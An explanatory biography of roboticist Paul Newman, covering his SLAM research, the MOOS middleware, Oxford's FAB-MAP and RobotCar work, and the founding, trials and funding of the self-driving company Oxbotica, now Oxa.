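# Paul Newman: from field robotics research to founding Oxa

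## What problem did Newman work on in Sydney, at Sonardyne and at MIT?

Paul Newman (born 1973) is a British roboticist who has spent his career studying how a vehicle can map a place it has never been in and find its own position there. He founded the Oxford Robotics Institute, and in 2014 he and his colleague Ingmar Posner founded the self-driving software company Oxbotica, which renamed itself Oxa in 2023.

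Newman studied engineering at Balliol College, Oxford, from 1991 to 1995. His family had no computer at home, and he first used one when he arrived at Oxford, according to *Instilling robots with lifelong learning*, a 2015 profile in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine, Ingenia. He was hooked by being able to write a text file that would make a car drive itself. After a year as a telecommunications engineer at Wandel & Goltermann, he moved to the Australian Centre for Field Robotics at the University of Sydney for a doctorate under Hugh Durrant-Whyte, who had lectured in engineering at Oxford until he took a chair in Sydney in 1995. Field robotics deals with machines that work outdoors, in places not prepared for them. Newman built an autonomous submarine as the test-bed for his research. GPS signals do not travel through seawater, and detailed maps of the seabed are rare.

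### Why mapping and localisation are circular

Localisation means estimating a vehicle's position and heading from its sensors. A landmark is a feature of the surroundings, such as a post, a rock or the corner of a building, that a robot can recognise again and place on its map.

A vehicle can work out where it is by measuring its distance and direction to a few landmarks that a surveyor has already mapped. If its position is always known with certainty, it can instead measure the landmarks and draw the map itself. *Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, a University of Sydney test case, treats each of these as a solved problem with many industrial uses. The difficulty arises when both the map and the position are unknown, because the vehicle needs each one to work out the other.

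Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, is the task of building a map of an unknown place while using that map to work out where the vehicle is. It isn't obvious that this can work, because an error in the vehicle's position causes an error in the map, which then causes further errors in position. These errors could compound until the map was useless. Durrant-Whyte and Bailey (2006), in *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, recalled that roboticists had seen a solution as a "holy grail" because it would make a robot truly autonomous.

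### How the estimate works

The Sydney group analysed a method that estimates the vehicle's state and the map together. For a vehicle on flat ground, the computer keeps a single list of the vehicle's two coordinates and heading, followed by two coordinates for each landmark found so far. It also keeps a covariance matrix, a table that describes the uncertainty in these numbers. The diagonal entries are variances, which give the expected squared error of each number. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much two errors tend to vary together.

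A Kalman filter, a standard procedure for combining uncertain measurements, then repeats two steps.

When the vehicle moves, the filter first predicts its new position from wheel and steering readings, or their underwater equivalents. Wheels can slip and currents can push the vehicle, so the filter raises the variance of the vehicle's position. The landmarks have not moved, so their variances stay the same.

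In the update step that follows, the sensor measures the offset to a landmark. The filter compares this with the offset predicted from its current estimates and corrects the estimates by a fraction of the difference. In one dimension, with a landmark at an exactly known position, that fraction is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the vehicle's position and R is the variance of the sensor. The vehicle's new variance is (1 − K)P. If P is 1 m² and R is 0.25 m², then K is 0.8, and one sighting reduces the vehicle's variance to 0.2 m².

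In SLAM nobody has surveyed the landmarks beforehand, so this easy gain disappears. When the vehicle first detects a landmark, the filter can only place it at the vehicle's estimated position plus the measured offset. If that estimated position is a metre too far east, every landmark the vehicle first detects from that spot goes on the map a metre too far east. The landmarks' errors are correlated because they all include the same error in the vehicle's position.

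SLAM works because of these correlations. Since the errors are correlated, better information about one landmark also corrects the estimated positions of the vehicle and the other landmarks, including ones that are out of range at the time. The computer has to store and revise the correlations in the covariance matrix, and dropping them would greatly reduce the computation but lose these corrections.

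### A worked example

In a simple example, a vehicle is parked on a straight track, so every position is a single number. The variance of the vehicle's position is 1 m². Its sensor measures the offset to two landmarks, A and B, and each reading has an independent error with a variance of 0.25 m². Nobody knows beforehand where A and B are.

The filter averages the readings from n sightings of each landmark, and the variance of each average is 0.25/n. The error in A's position on the map is the vehicle's error plus the averaged sensor error for A, so its variance is 1 + 0.25/n. The same holds for B. Subtracting A's position from B's gives the distance between them and cancels the vehicle error, which is the same in both positions. Only the two sensor errors remain, so the variance of the distance is 0.25/n + 0.25/n, or 0.5/n.

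| Sightings of each landmark | Variance of each landmark's position (m²) | Variance of the distance between them (m²) | Correlation of the two position errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.0025 | 0.005 | 0.998 |

After 25 sightings, the distance between the landmarks has a typical error of about 14 centimetres, while each landmark's own position is still off by about a metre. More sightings shrink the first error towards zero but barely reduce the second, because the vehicle's starting position was uncertain by about a metre. The shape of the map becomes exact, but the whole map may be a metre too far along the track.

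More sightings cannot fix this, because every sensor reading would stay the same if the vehicle and all the landmarks shifted one metre east together. But if the vehicle received its exact position from an outside source after the 25th sighting, the variance of each landmark's position would immediately drop from 1.01 to 0.01 m².

In the same example, a filter that ignored the correlations would treat the two landmark errors as independent. It would add their variances and get a variance of 2.02 m² for the distance between the landmarks, about a hundred times the true value.

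### What the Sydney proofs established

Newman's 1999 thesis, *On the structure and solution of the simultaneous localisation and map building problem*, and the journal paper that followed it showed that the same pattern holds in general. In that paper, *A solution to the simultaneous localization and map building (SLAM) problem* (2001), Dissanayake, Newman, Steven Clark, Durrant-Whyte and Michael Csorba proved that a vehicle can start at an unknown location in an unknown environment and, using only relative observations, converge on a perfect relative map.

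The argument rests on three properties of the covariance matrix. The first is that observations never make the map worse. The determinant of the landmarks' covariance matrix, which measures the total volume of uncertainty, never rises as observations come in, and the same is true of the part of the matrix for any group of landmarks. In the example, the determinant after n sightings is (1 + 0.25/n)² − 1, which falls from 0.5625 at the first sighting to 0.0201 at the 25th.

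As the number of observations grows, the landmark errors also become fully correlated. The last column of the table shows this correlation approaching 1. Once the errors are fully correlated, knowing the exact position of one landmark is enough to know the positions of all the others. In this sense, the relative map ends up with zero uncertainty.

The third property is that the absolute accuracy of the map and of the vehicle's position can't get better than a limit that depends only on how uncertain the vehicle's position was at the start. In the example, that limit is 1 m².

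The proof derives the floor for a single landmark in the best case, where the vehicle's own motion adds no uncertainty, as when it is parked. The floor is therefore a bound that no real system will beat, rather than a forecast of the accuracy that a real system, with slipping wheels and many landmarks, will reach.

The "solution" in the thesis title is a practical method as well as a proof. Newman worked with relative maps, which store the displacements between landmarks instead of their absolute positions. In the worked example, the map would store the distance from A to B, in which the vehicle's error cancels. However, separately estimated displacements may be inconsistent, because the displacements from A to B and from B to C should add up to the displacement from A to C, and noisy estimates generally don't. Newman's geometric projection filter adjusted the estimates so that they did.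 Csorba had worked on relative maps before him, in 1997, so the group shared the idea.

The 2001 journal article, which has five authors, fits the description "one of the most cited papers in the field", and the count of more than 3,000 citations almost certainly belongs to it. Some accounts of Newman's life apply both to his thesis.

### The experiment and the limits of the theory

In the 2001 paper, Dissanayake and his co-authors also tested the method outdoors on a real vehicle. A millimetre-wave radar supplied the relative observations of landmarks. They compared the finished map with the landmarks' true positions, which surveyors had measured. This was a proper check of the map's accuracy, because a filter's own variances only show how accurate the map should be if all the assumptions hold.

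The trial also raised two practical problems that the proofs do not cover. The first, map management, is deciding which detections to add to the map and which landmarks to remove. The second, data association, is matching each new sighting to the right landmark. A wrong match can do lasting damage because the correlations spread the false correction to the rest of the map. The trial showed how to handle both problems in one outdoor environment, but it did not show that the method would work in every environment.

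The convergence proofs assume linear models, in which errors simply add, as they do on the straight track. The proofs do not automatically apply to a vehicle that turns, because its position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and a small error in heading becomes a large error in position after a long drive. Engineers handle these nonlinear relationships with the extended Kalman filter, which replaces them with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. When that estimate is poor, the approximation is poor too, and the filter can underestimate the error in its results.

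Computation was the more pressing limit then. With N landmarks on flat ground, the list has 2N + 3 numbers and the covariance matrix has (2N + 3)² entries. A hundred landmarks give about 41,000 entries, and a thousand give about four million. Every sighting can change all of them, so ten times as many landmarks means roughly a hundred times the work per update. That is hard to manage on a vehicle that has to localise itself several times a second.

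Much of the later work addressed these gaps. In *Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (SLAM)*, Bailey and Durrant-Whyte (2006) described most of it as an effort to reduce computation while keeping the estimates consistent. Researchers also worked on nonlinearity, data association and the description of landmarks. In *Field Deployment of the Simultaneous Localisation and Mapping Algorithm*, Williams, Dissanayake and Durrant-Whyte (2002) reported runs of SLAM on a land vehicle and on a submersible in the ocean. The Sydney group also released code with raw laser and dead-reckoning data (position estimates from the vehicle's own motion), so that others could compare their methods on the same drive. The 2001 experiment used radar, but most later systems use cameras or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In 2006 Durrant-Whyte and Bailey called the "solution" of SLAM, in their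 own quotation marks, one of the notable successes of robotics in the previous decade.

### Sonardyne and the Deepwater Horizon claim

In 1999 Newman returned to Britain as a navigation engineer at Sonardyne International, a company with its origins in the North Sea oil business. Sonardyne worked on the commercial version of his research problem, helping companies locate the remotely operated vehicles they run underwater. Offshore, a vehicle usually exchanges acoustic signals with beacons and works out its position from the travel times. This works well, but someone has to put the beacons there first, and SLAM is an attempt to do without such preparation.

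Newman stayed at Sonardyne for about a year. Some biographies say he wrote the navigation algorithms that underpinned the autonomous vehicles at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Ingenia says only that he worked on navigation technology for underwater service vehicles, and that this technology "went on to play a part" in fixing the leak. Ingenia's wording is safer because Newman had left Sonardyne ten years before the spill, which gave other engineers a lot of time to change the technology. It is also doubtful that the vehicles were autonomous, since Ingenia describes the company's business in terms of remotely operated ones.

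### MIT and underwater SLAM

Newman returned to research in late 2000 at the Department of Ocean Engineering of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was a post-doc and then a research scientist until early 2003. He worked on large-scale navigation, on land and in the ocean, with John Leonard, another former student of Durrant-Whyte's and one of the early SLAM researchers. According to his Oxford Robotics Institute biography, Newman's work at MIT produced algorithms and software for robust autonomous navigation in both settings.

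The Sydney work had left the problem of large-scale mapping open. The convergence proofs hold for a map of any size, but a filter that updates every entry of the matrix at every sighting soon becomes too slow for a long mission. An underwater vehicle also usually has to rely on sonar, whose echoes are sparse and easy to confuse, so matching a sighting to the right landmark is harder. While submerged, the vehicle also has no GPS fix to correct a drifting map.

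### MOOS

Newman's most durable work from his MIT years is probably the software MOOS, the Mission Oriented Operating Suite. He wrote the first version between 2000 and 2003 for an underwater vehicle, the Odyssey II. MOOS is middleware, software that sits between the computer's operating system and the programs that run the robot, and it passes information between those programs. In his later report, *MOOS*, Newman uses the name for a set of libraries and applications for mobile robot research, ranging from low-level communication and vehicle control to navigation, path planning, mission task scheduling, and mission logging and playback.

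A robot needs to run many programs at once, such as one to read the depth sensor, one to estimate position and one to drive the propeller. In MOOS, these programs communicate only through a central server, the MOOSDB. A program publishes data to the server as a named variable with a value and a time. Programs that need the variable subscribe to it by name, and the server sends them each new value. For example, the control program and the logger might both subscribe to the current depth, which the depth program publishes without needing any information about which programs subscribe.

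This design lets an engineer replace the depth sensor, or substitute a simulator, without changing the control program. The programs can run on several computers, as long as they can all reach the server. Because every change to a variable passes through the server, a logger can record the entire mission for later playback. Engineers can also watch any variable while the robot runs, or set one by hand to see the effect ("scoping" and "poking" in MIT's teaching slides). The obvious drawback is that everything depends on one server.

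At MIT, Michael Benjamin and others extended the system into MOOS-IvP by adding the helm, a program that weighs the demands of several behaviours, such as following a route and avoiding a collision, and chooses a heading and speed. *MOOS Overview* (Benjamin and Novitzky, 2020) lists support for MOOS-IvP from the US Office of Naval Research going back to 2000. Newman stayed involved after he returned to Oxford in 2003 and moved from underwater robots to cars. He co-authored *A Tour of MOOS-IvP Autonomy Software Modules* (Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues, 2009), which names Oxford, MIT and a US Navy undersea warfare centre as the organisations that maintained the code.

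Ingenia's description of MOOS as an industry standard with widespread academic and commercial use fits marine research better than robotics as a whole, where MOOS competes with the Robot Operating System (ROS) and other packages. Benjamin (2026) was still teaching MOOS to MIT students in the spring of 2026, more than two decades after Newman wrote it, and Marine Technology News reports that research programmes around the world widely use MOOS-IvP. However, some of these users wanted to move to Neptune for operational work. Neptune is a rival system from the company SeeByte that the US, Canadian and British navies have used, and SeeByte and MIT agreed to make the two systems work together.

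## What did Newman's research group at Oxford achieve?

Newman returned to Oxford in early 2003 as a departmental lecturer and set up the Mobile Robotics Group (MRG), which worked mainly on road vehicles. Much of its work dealt with how a vehicle can recognise a place it has already mapped, a problem the Sydney proofs had left open. The group first tackled this for vehicles whose position estimate had drifted, and later for streets that look different because the light, weather or season has changed.

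### Posts and funding

Newman became University Lecturer in Information Engineering and a fellow of New College in 2005, then BP Professor of Information Engineering and a fellow of Keble College in 2012. Sources differ on his title just before 2012. Ingenia lists him as Reader in Engineering Science, a rank below professor, from 2008 to 2012, while his Oxford Robotics Institute biography lists him as Professor of Engineering Science from 2010. Both could be nearly right if Oxford made him a reader in 2008 and gave him the title of professor in 2010.

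By 2015 the MRG had 45 people, and Newman estimated that its work was about 80% software and 20% hardware. He compared running it to running a company. He formed a club of companies interested in autonomous systems instead of signing research contracts with single firms. The companies heard the group's ideas and described their own problems in return. Newman reasoned that one partner could lead the group to work on a problem nobody else had, whereas several partners would balance each other. He also hired a small team of engineers to help the researchers turn their ideas into working machines, which Ingenia describes as unusual for an academic group.

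Much of the group's money came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. In 2010 it gave Newman a £1.5 million Leadership Fellowship for infrastructure-free navigation, which does not depend on GPS, beacons or equipment built into the road. Newman was happy to use GPS where it worked, but it has no signal indoors or in caves, attackers can jam it, and he did not think a car could rely on it to stop at a traffic light. He said he could not have concentrated on building a large group without the fellowship.

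A programme grant of nearly £5 million followed in 2014. *Oxbotica*, a case study that the University of Oxford wrote for a national research assessment, gives 2010 for the programme grant and 2015 for the fellowship. This looks like a slip, because the group had already thanked EPSRC for the fellowship in a 2012 paper.

### FAB-MAP: recognising a place by its appearance

A SLAM system needs to detect when the vehicle has returned to a place on its map, which roboticists call closing the loop. After a long drive, the estimated position may be so inaccurate that the system looks for the old landmarks in the wrong place. A false match is worse than a missed one, as with the Sydney filter.

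Cummins and Newman (2008) proposed *FAB-MAP*, short for fast appearance-based mapping, which relies almost entirely on camera images. The main difficulty is that different places can look alike, especially in a city full of brick walls and repeated archways.

FAB-MAP first turns each image into a set of "visual words". A program finds distinctive patches in the image and describes each one with 128 numbers. The researchers had already grouped patches from 2,800 photographs of city streets into about 11,000 clusters, each of which is a word. One word, for example, usually corresponds to the top-left corner of a window. For each new image, FAB-MAP records whether each word appears, but not where.

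Each place on the map has a list of probabilities, one for each word, that the object producing that word is there. A single image is enough to start the list. The calculation also allows for detector errors. Cummins and Newman estimated that the detector would miss a word 39% of the time when its object was there.

The computer compares the places using Bayes' rule:

P(place | image) = P(image | place) × P(place) / P(image)

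P(place) is the probability, before seeing the image, of being at that place, and P(image | place) is the probability that the place would produce such an image. Dividing by P(image), the total over all possible places, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A common word is weak evidence of location, even when it fits the place well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vehicle is equally likely to be at place A or place B, and the camera records a brick texture that appears in 80% of images at A and 60% at B. The probability of A rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If the camera instead records a rare sign that appears in 80% of images at A and 1% at B, the probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.01), or 99%.

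However, the vehicle may be somewhere it has never been, and if the total covered only the mapped places, the computer would have to pick one of them. FAB-MAP therefore adds a term for "somewhere new", and estimates it by treating the 2,800 training photographs as a sample of unmapped places. In the example, suppose A, B and somewhere new are equally likely at first, and that 60% of images from new places contain the brick texture and 1% contain the sign. Seeing the brick now raises the probability of A from 33% to only 40%, while seeing the sign still raises it to 98%.

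A brick wall may produce ten different words that usually occur together. If the computer counted them as ten independent clues, each with the 80% and 60% from the first example, the probability of A would rise to 95%, even though the wall is only one clue. Ideally the computer would use the probability of every combination of words, but with 11,000 words there are far too many combinations to learn.

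Cummins and Newman settled for a Chow Liu tree, a model in which each word depends directly on at most one other. An algorithm picks the links that best preserve the information about which words appear together. Once the computer detects one corner of a window, the other corners become more probable, so detecting them adds little evidence. In one case from the paper, five window words were 4,778 times more likely to appear together under the tree than under a model that treats words as independent. The tree also helps when something disappears, such as a window hidden by a change in the light, because the computer can treat the missing words as largely a single change.

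The researchers tested the method on two drives with a robot that took pictures to its left and right about every 1.5 metres. On the City Centre drive, the robot went twice round a loop among traffic and pedestrians, covering 2 km and taking 2,474 images. On the 1.9 km New College drive, it took 2,146 images and passed through a medieval cloister with identical arches.

The computer accepted a match only if its probability was above 99%, and it made no false matches on either drive. It found 37% of the possible image matches in the City Centre and 48% at New College (47% in the paper's own table). A vehicle that returns to a street takes many pictures there and does not need all of them to match, so the missed matches are less serious than they sound. With independent words in place of the tree, the computer would have found 31% and 40%.

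The training photographs contained no iron railings, so the system had not learned that the visual words from railings occur together, and it gave a high probability to a match between two different places with railings. It made a similar mistake when the same truck appeared in two places. Neither match passed the 99% threshold. In a preliminary indoor test with a hand-held camera, the method still found 46% of matches using the outdoor vocabulary, which surprised the researchers.

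The system needed up to 5.9 seconds to process each image, but the robot captured one about every 2 seconds, so the system was slightly too slow to run live on the computer they used. But processing time grew only in proportion to the number of places. With an earlier method by Ho and Newman, it grew with the cube of the number of images, so twice as many images took eight times as long. By 2009 Cummins and Newman had a modified version that could recognise places along a 1,000 km drive.

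### Experience-based navigation

A car in daily use also has to recognise a street in snow, at dusk or after the leaves have fallen. Churchill and Newman (2012), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, argued against trying to combine all these appearances in one map, because the details that a camera picks out on a tree in winter are different from those it picks out in summer. They proposed to keep several separate memories of the same place, which they called experiences, and published a journal version in 2013. The method works as follows:

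1. A pair of cameras films the road. A visual odometry program compares each pair of frames with the previous pair to estimate how the car has moved and where nearby landmarks are in three dimensions.
2. On the first visit, the computer saves this output as an experience. It consists of a chain of frames, the movements between them and the landmarks.
3. On later visits, a separate program called a localiser tries to match the live images to each relevant experience. A localiser counts as lost if it finds fewer than 5% of the landmarks it looks for, or if its estimate of the car's movement differs too much from the visual odometry.
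4. If enough localisers succeed, the computer discards the new output. If too few succeed, it saves the output as a new experience until they recover.

The computer therefore stores more experiences where the scene changes often. In the tests, it needed many for a car park and for a stretch of road under trees, and few for places that looked much the same every day.

This method only links experiences, whereas the Sydney filter put everything into one map with a single set of coordinates. When a live frame matches two experiences at once, the computer records that the two stored frames show the same place. If one localiser later fails there, the computer can use the link to restart it from one that is still working.

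Churchill and Newman drove their test vehicle, the Wildcat, on 53 runs over three months at Begbroke Science Park near Oxford. The runs, 37 km in all, followed two partly overlapping loops of about 0.7 km each, at different times of day and in different weather. For comparison, they also worked out what would have happened if the car had only one other run to rely on. In a follow-up paper, *Continually Improving Large Scale Long Term Visual Navigation of a Vehicle*, they used the same 53 runs to test different ways of linking experiences.

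| What the car could use | Average share of the driving for which it was lost |
|---|---|
| One other run | 65.8% |
| All saved experiences, without links to restart lost localisers | 34.93% |
| All saved experiences, linked during the drive (the 2012 method) | 23.35% |
| All saved experiences, linked between drives using GPS | 19.89% |
| All saved experiences, linked using GPS and then checked against the images | 17.05% |

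These results are good evidence for keeping more than one memory of a place. The rows for saved experiences include the first run and the first drive round the second loop, when the car had no saved experience of the road, so they overstate how often it would get lost on a familiar one. Failures became rarer over repeated drives, except for a jump when the group first drove at dusk on wet roads. Sunny days remained harder than overcast ones, probably because of shadows.

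The test also covered only one small site, and the researchers let a lost car get outside help at only 14 set points on each loop. The best version used GPS between drives to suggest which frames to link, but the car did not need GPS to find its position while driving.

More experiences also mean more computing. Linegar, Churchill and Newman (2015), in *Work Smart, Not Hard*, found that with only two of the Wildcat's 16 available processor cores, the car got lost more often as its memory grew, because the computer wasted time on experiences that did not match. They had the computer record which experiences the car had used together on earlier drives. If the car has just matched two experiences from sunny days, the computer next tries the ones that followed them on earlier drives. Nobody has to label the weather, since the program only counts which experiences were used together.

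They tested this on 206 km of recordings from three routes:

- the 0.7 km Begbroke loop (75 km, or roughly 107 laps)
- a 2.2 km route in the city, with the camera on a bicycle's handlebars (56 km, or about 25 laps)
- a 7.6 km route through central Oxford (76 km, or 10 laps).

With two cores, the new method made the car up to five times less likely to travel more than 10 metres without a match. The largest gain was at Begbroke, where the computer had the most earlier drives to learn from. If the car went 10 metres without a match, it used FAB-MAP to work out its location again.

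### RobotCar and its dataset

The group's best-known vehicle was RobotCar, a modified Nissan Leaf. When the car arrived, Newman told his researchers to put aside their usual work and gave them three months to make it drive itself. He told Ingenia that they learned from the deadline how often something they thought they could do worked only some of the time.

In 2013 the group tested RobotCar on public roads. The University of Oxford calls it the first autonomous vehicle on UK roads, while the encyclopedia article *Paul Newman (engineer)* calls it the first permitted on them. The second claim is narrower, so it is safer to rely on. The prototype system used radar, cameras and lidar, and did not need GPS. It later became a starting point for Oxbotica's software, and the car went to the Science Museum in London.

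RobotCar's most widely used product is probably the data it collected. *1 Year, 1000km*, by Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues, describes how the group drove a route of about 10 km through central Oxford more than 100 times between May 2014 and December 2015. The recordings cover 1,010 km and take up 23.15 terabytes. They include almost 20 million images from six cameras, along with lidar and GPS data. The dataset shows what a self-driving car's sensors would record, but a person drove the car throughout.

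Earlier driving datasets had focused on tasks such as detecting pedestrians. The Oxford team wanted other researchers to be able to test localisation on the same streets under very different conditions, so it drove them in heavy rain, snow and direct sun, and at night. Roadworks also changed the route, and one junction with traffic lights became a roundabout. Newman said in the University of Oxford's interview *Professor Paul Newman* that storing everything had recently become trivial, so the group kept all that its cars saw instead of picking out the interesting parts.

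At first the dataset lacked a reliable record of the car's position. GPS reception varied so much that the team advised against using its positions as the correct answer in tests. Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues (2020) provided a reliable record for 72 of the drives in *Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset*. They combined the raw GPS and motion-sensor recordings with data from fixed ground stations to work out the car's position to within centimetres. By December 2025 the original dataset paper by Maddern and colleagues had 1,094 citations in the citation index Scinapse.

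### How far learned features have replaced these methods

FAB-MAP and experience-based navigation both use hand-designed features, with fixed rules for finding a patch or corner and describing it in numbers. Such features often fail to match between day and night or summer and winter. Much of the newer research uses neural networks that learn from data which features to compare.

Newman's own recent work has moved the same way, judging by the papers on his Oxford departmental profile, *Professor Paul Newman*. *Fantastic features and where to find them*, which he wrote with Ramtoula, Lajoie and De Martini for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, combines features from several foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The paper uses probing, which usually means training a small model on the internal outputs of a large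 one. This approach starts with features that other people's models have already learned, whereas in 2008 Cummins and Newman had to build their own vocabulary from street photographs.

Another 2025 paper, *Robot-relay*, uses learned networks to hand over a robot's guidance from one sensor to the next across a building.

Learned features have largely replaced visual words and hand-designed landmarks in the group's research, but the group still stores several memories of a place and works with probabilities. The title of a 2024 paper by Newman and three colleagues refers to "experience ranking" with a neural measure of similarity. Linegar and his co-authors had tackled the same problem of choosing among stored experiences in 2015, by counting past matches. *Bayesian Radar Cosplace* (2025) estimates how uncertain a radar system is about which place it has recognised, and such uncertainty was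 also central to FAB-MAP.

### The Oxford Robotics Institute and Newman's present post

In 2016 Newman founded the Oxford Robotics Institute within the Department of Engineering Science. The institute had grown from a single research group in 2003 to 100 people in seven groups, according to India Education Diary's article *Oxford Robotics Institute Honored with Prestigious Queen’s Anniversary Prize for Innovation*. The MRG became one of these groups and kept working on navigation. Others study soft robots, planning for robots that work for long periods, and machine learning for brain-computer interfaces.

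Newman directed the institute until 2022, when Nick Hawes succeeded him. Hawes had led a group at the University of Birmingham that applied artificial intelligence to robots, and he joined Oxford in September 2017. His departmental profile, the University of Oxford's *Nick Hawes*, names him as director but doesn't say when he was appointed. Speakout UK, a speakers' agency, gives the year as 2022, which matches the date of Newman's departure in *Paul Newman (engineer)*. Keble College's website still called Newman the director in July 2026.

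Newman apparently still holds the BP chair. His University of Oxford departmental profile listed him as BP Professor in late November 2026. His Oxford Robotics Institute profile did the same in early December and also named him as the MRG's principal investigator. Both profiles still use his company's old name, Oxbotica, so Oxford does not seem to update them very carefully.

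## How did the Oxford research become Oxa, and what does Newman do there now?

Newman has been Oxa's chief executive since early 2026. Before that he was its chief technology officer, while three other people ran the business in succession. The company has raised more than $300 million and tested its software in pods, airport vans, cars and shuttles, but its sales are still small. Newman has now set aside driving on public roads to sell complete self-driving systems to ports, airports, yards and factories.

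### What Newman and Posner took out of the university

The company dates from 30 September 2014, according to Endole's *Oxa Autonomy Ltd*, a summary of the British company register. In its case study on Oxbotica, the University of Oxford says the company grew out of prototype software that had already driven RobotCar, which let it trade from its first day. The university also counts 22 registered patents from the research.

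The prototype's radar, cameras and lidar worked independently, so the car did not rely on any one of them. Its maps drew on Churchill and Newman's experience-based navigation. The university says this work produced maps that take the same time to update regardless of their size, unlike the Sydney filter's maps.

The founders also took with them an overall software design which, like MOOS, consists of separate programs that pass messages to each other. This design is commercially attractive because a customer can combine Oxbotica's programs with another supplier's. The university gives the example of Wenco, a Canadian company that manages fleets of mining vehicles, and says some markets would not accept a closed system.

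By 2016 Oxbotica had turned the prototype into two products. Selenium drove the vehicle, and Caesium managed fleets.

Posner is a professor of engineering science at Oxford who specialises in applied artificial intelligence. Newman's research was mostly about locating the vehicle, while Posner also worked on identifying its surroundings. One of the papers the university lists as a foundation of the company, by Wang and Posner, is about detecting objects in lidar point clouds. Newman and Posner designed the prototype together. Newman then became chief technology officer, but the university lists Posner only as a founder.

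The company decided early on to sell software and leave the vehicles to others. Colin McManus, an engineer there since the beginning, told Lofthouse (2023) in *Oxa in the Driving Seat* that Newman proposed not pursuing a robotaxi, a driverless taxi that passengers hail with an app. In 2014 a robotaxi seemed far too ambitious for a first project. McManus was a little anxious that a company building software for every kind of vehicle might fall behind those that concentrated on one.

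Newman explained Oxbotica's focus on software to MPs in October 2022. "We just build the software," he said, according to the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022). Other companies already made vehicles and sensors, and the same software could drive a mining truck, an airport tug or a shuttle. Oxbotica's aim was software that could drive any vehicle in any place, which it called universal autonomy. This required navigation that didn't rely on infrastructure such as beacons. Otherwise, Newman said, the company would have had to ask every industry it worked with to install them.

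### The trials

Oxbotica tested its software mainly in trials with public money or industrial partners.

| Date | Project and place | Vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | LUTZ Pathfinder, Milton Keynes | Small passenger pods | Ran Selenium, and ended with a public demonstration |
| 2017 | GATEway, Greenwich | Seven shuttles and a grocery van | Shuttles used a two-mile riverside path with walkers and cyclists; the van made deliveries for Ocado |
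| 2018 | Heathrow Airport | A cargo vehicle | Drove a cargo route around the airfield perimeter for three weeks |
| 2017–2019 | DRIVEN, London and Oxford | Ford Mondeos | Drove on public roads, including in Stratford, east London |
| 2021 | Project Endeavour, Birmingham, London and Oxford | Ford Mondeos | Ran a trial of Level 4 cars, which can drive themselves without human help within set limits |
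| May 2022 | Oxford | An electric vehicle with no seats | Made a journey with nobody on board |

DRIVEN was the largest of these that Oxbotica led, with an £8.6 million public grant. Its partners included insurers and the university. The University of Oxford says the London runs in autumn 2019 were the first trial of autonomous vehicles on the city's roads. It also says the LUTZ pods showed that such vehicles could work in a town and that the people who met them would accept them. The evidence for acceptance is thin, because the university was writing to show the impact of its research and the praise it quotes comes from the director of the programme that ran the trial.

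Newman decided at the end of 2021 that the company was ready to send out a vehicle with no operator, and the journey took place in 2022. He told MPs that officials were delighted, then mildly panicked, and then began working out how to do it. The police, the Crown Prosecution Service, insurers and the national standards body all examined the plan. The vehicle had no seat, so nobody inside could take over. Oxford University Innovation's *Oxa* calls the trip Europe's first zero-occupancy journey on publicly accessible roads. One journey can't show how reliable the software was, and getting so many agencies to agree to it may have been the greater achievement.

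Two other "firsts" are easy to confuse. RobotCar, the university's car, went onto public roads in 2013. The company's claim is about 2016. In its *Response to the Automated Vehicles Bill Call for Evidence*, Oxa claims only to have been the first company to trial self-driving technology on UK public roads after the government published its code of practice for such trials, so both claims can be true. The Intellectual Property Office's *Autonomous vehicles and IP* (2024) dates the company's "first" about five years too late by attaching it to Project Endeavour.

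### Taxis by 2021 and shuttles by 2024

In October 2018 Addison Lee, a London private hire company, announced an alliance with Oxbotica, aiming to have self-driving taxis in the city by 2021. The two companies began mapping the streets of Canary Wharf. Attwood, in *Private hire firm plots self-driving cars in London by 2021*, reported that they planned to expand abroad afterwards, starting with New York.

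They missed the date by years. London's first robotaxi service came from two other companies, Wayve and Uber, and still had a driver in the seat in September 2026, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

Newman made the second forecast himself. By late 2021, Oxbotica was working with ZF, a large German car parts supplier, to develop a self-driving system for passenger shuttles in major cities. Newman told MPs in October 2022 that production would begin at the end of 2024. Each shuttle would carry about 16 people, and he hoped Britain would use them first. In July 2023, Lofthouse still expected a German partner of Oxa's to launch a service by the end of 2024, and gave an airport parking bus as an example.

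It is unclear whether ZF ever built these shuttles. ZF invested in the company in 2023, but when Oxa announced its next funding round in March 2026, it did not name ZF among the investors or the customers it planned to expand with, which were DHL, Vantec and BP. At the least, the plan was no longer central to Oxa's business.

Oxa's first commercial deployment was passenger shuttles in Jacksonville, Florida, on 27 February 2024, according to the Intellectual Property Office. In *Industrial Mobile Autonomy is Inevitable*, an essay he published in May 2026, Newman wrote that an Oxa customer carried 20,000 members of the public on a public transport system in 2025. He did not name the customer, though Jacksonville would fit. Spread over a full year, 20,000 passengers is about 55 a day, which is a small service.

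### Money and chief executives

Under Graeme Smith, its first chief executive, Oxbotica raised £14 million (about $18 million) in 2018 from investors including IP Group, which backs university companies. Ozgur Tohumcu replaced Smith in May 2019, and the company raised another $47 million in January 2021. Gavin Jackson, who had been a managing director at Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, took over in December 2021.

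In January 2023, under Jackson, Oxbotica raised another $140 million from investors including BP, Ocado and ZF, all of which had a use for the software. That brought the total raised to about $225 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Oxa strengthens leadership team to drive next phase of autonomous vehicle growth*, which also reported that Newman had become president while remaining chief technology officer.

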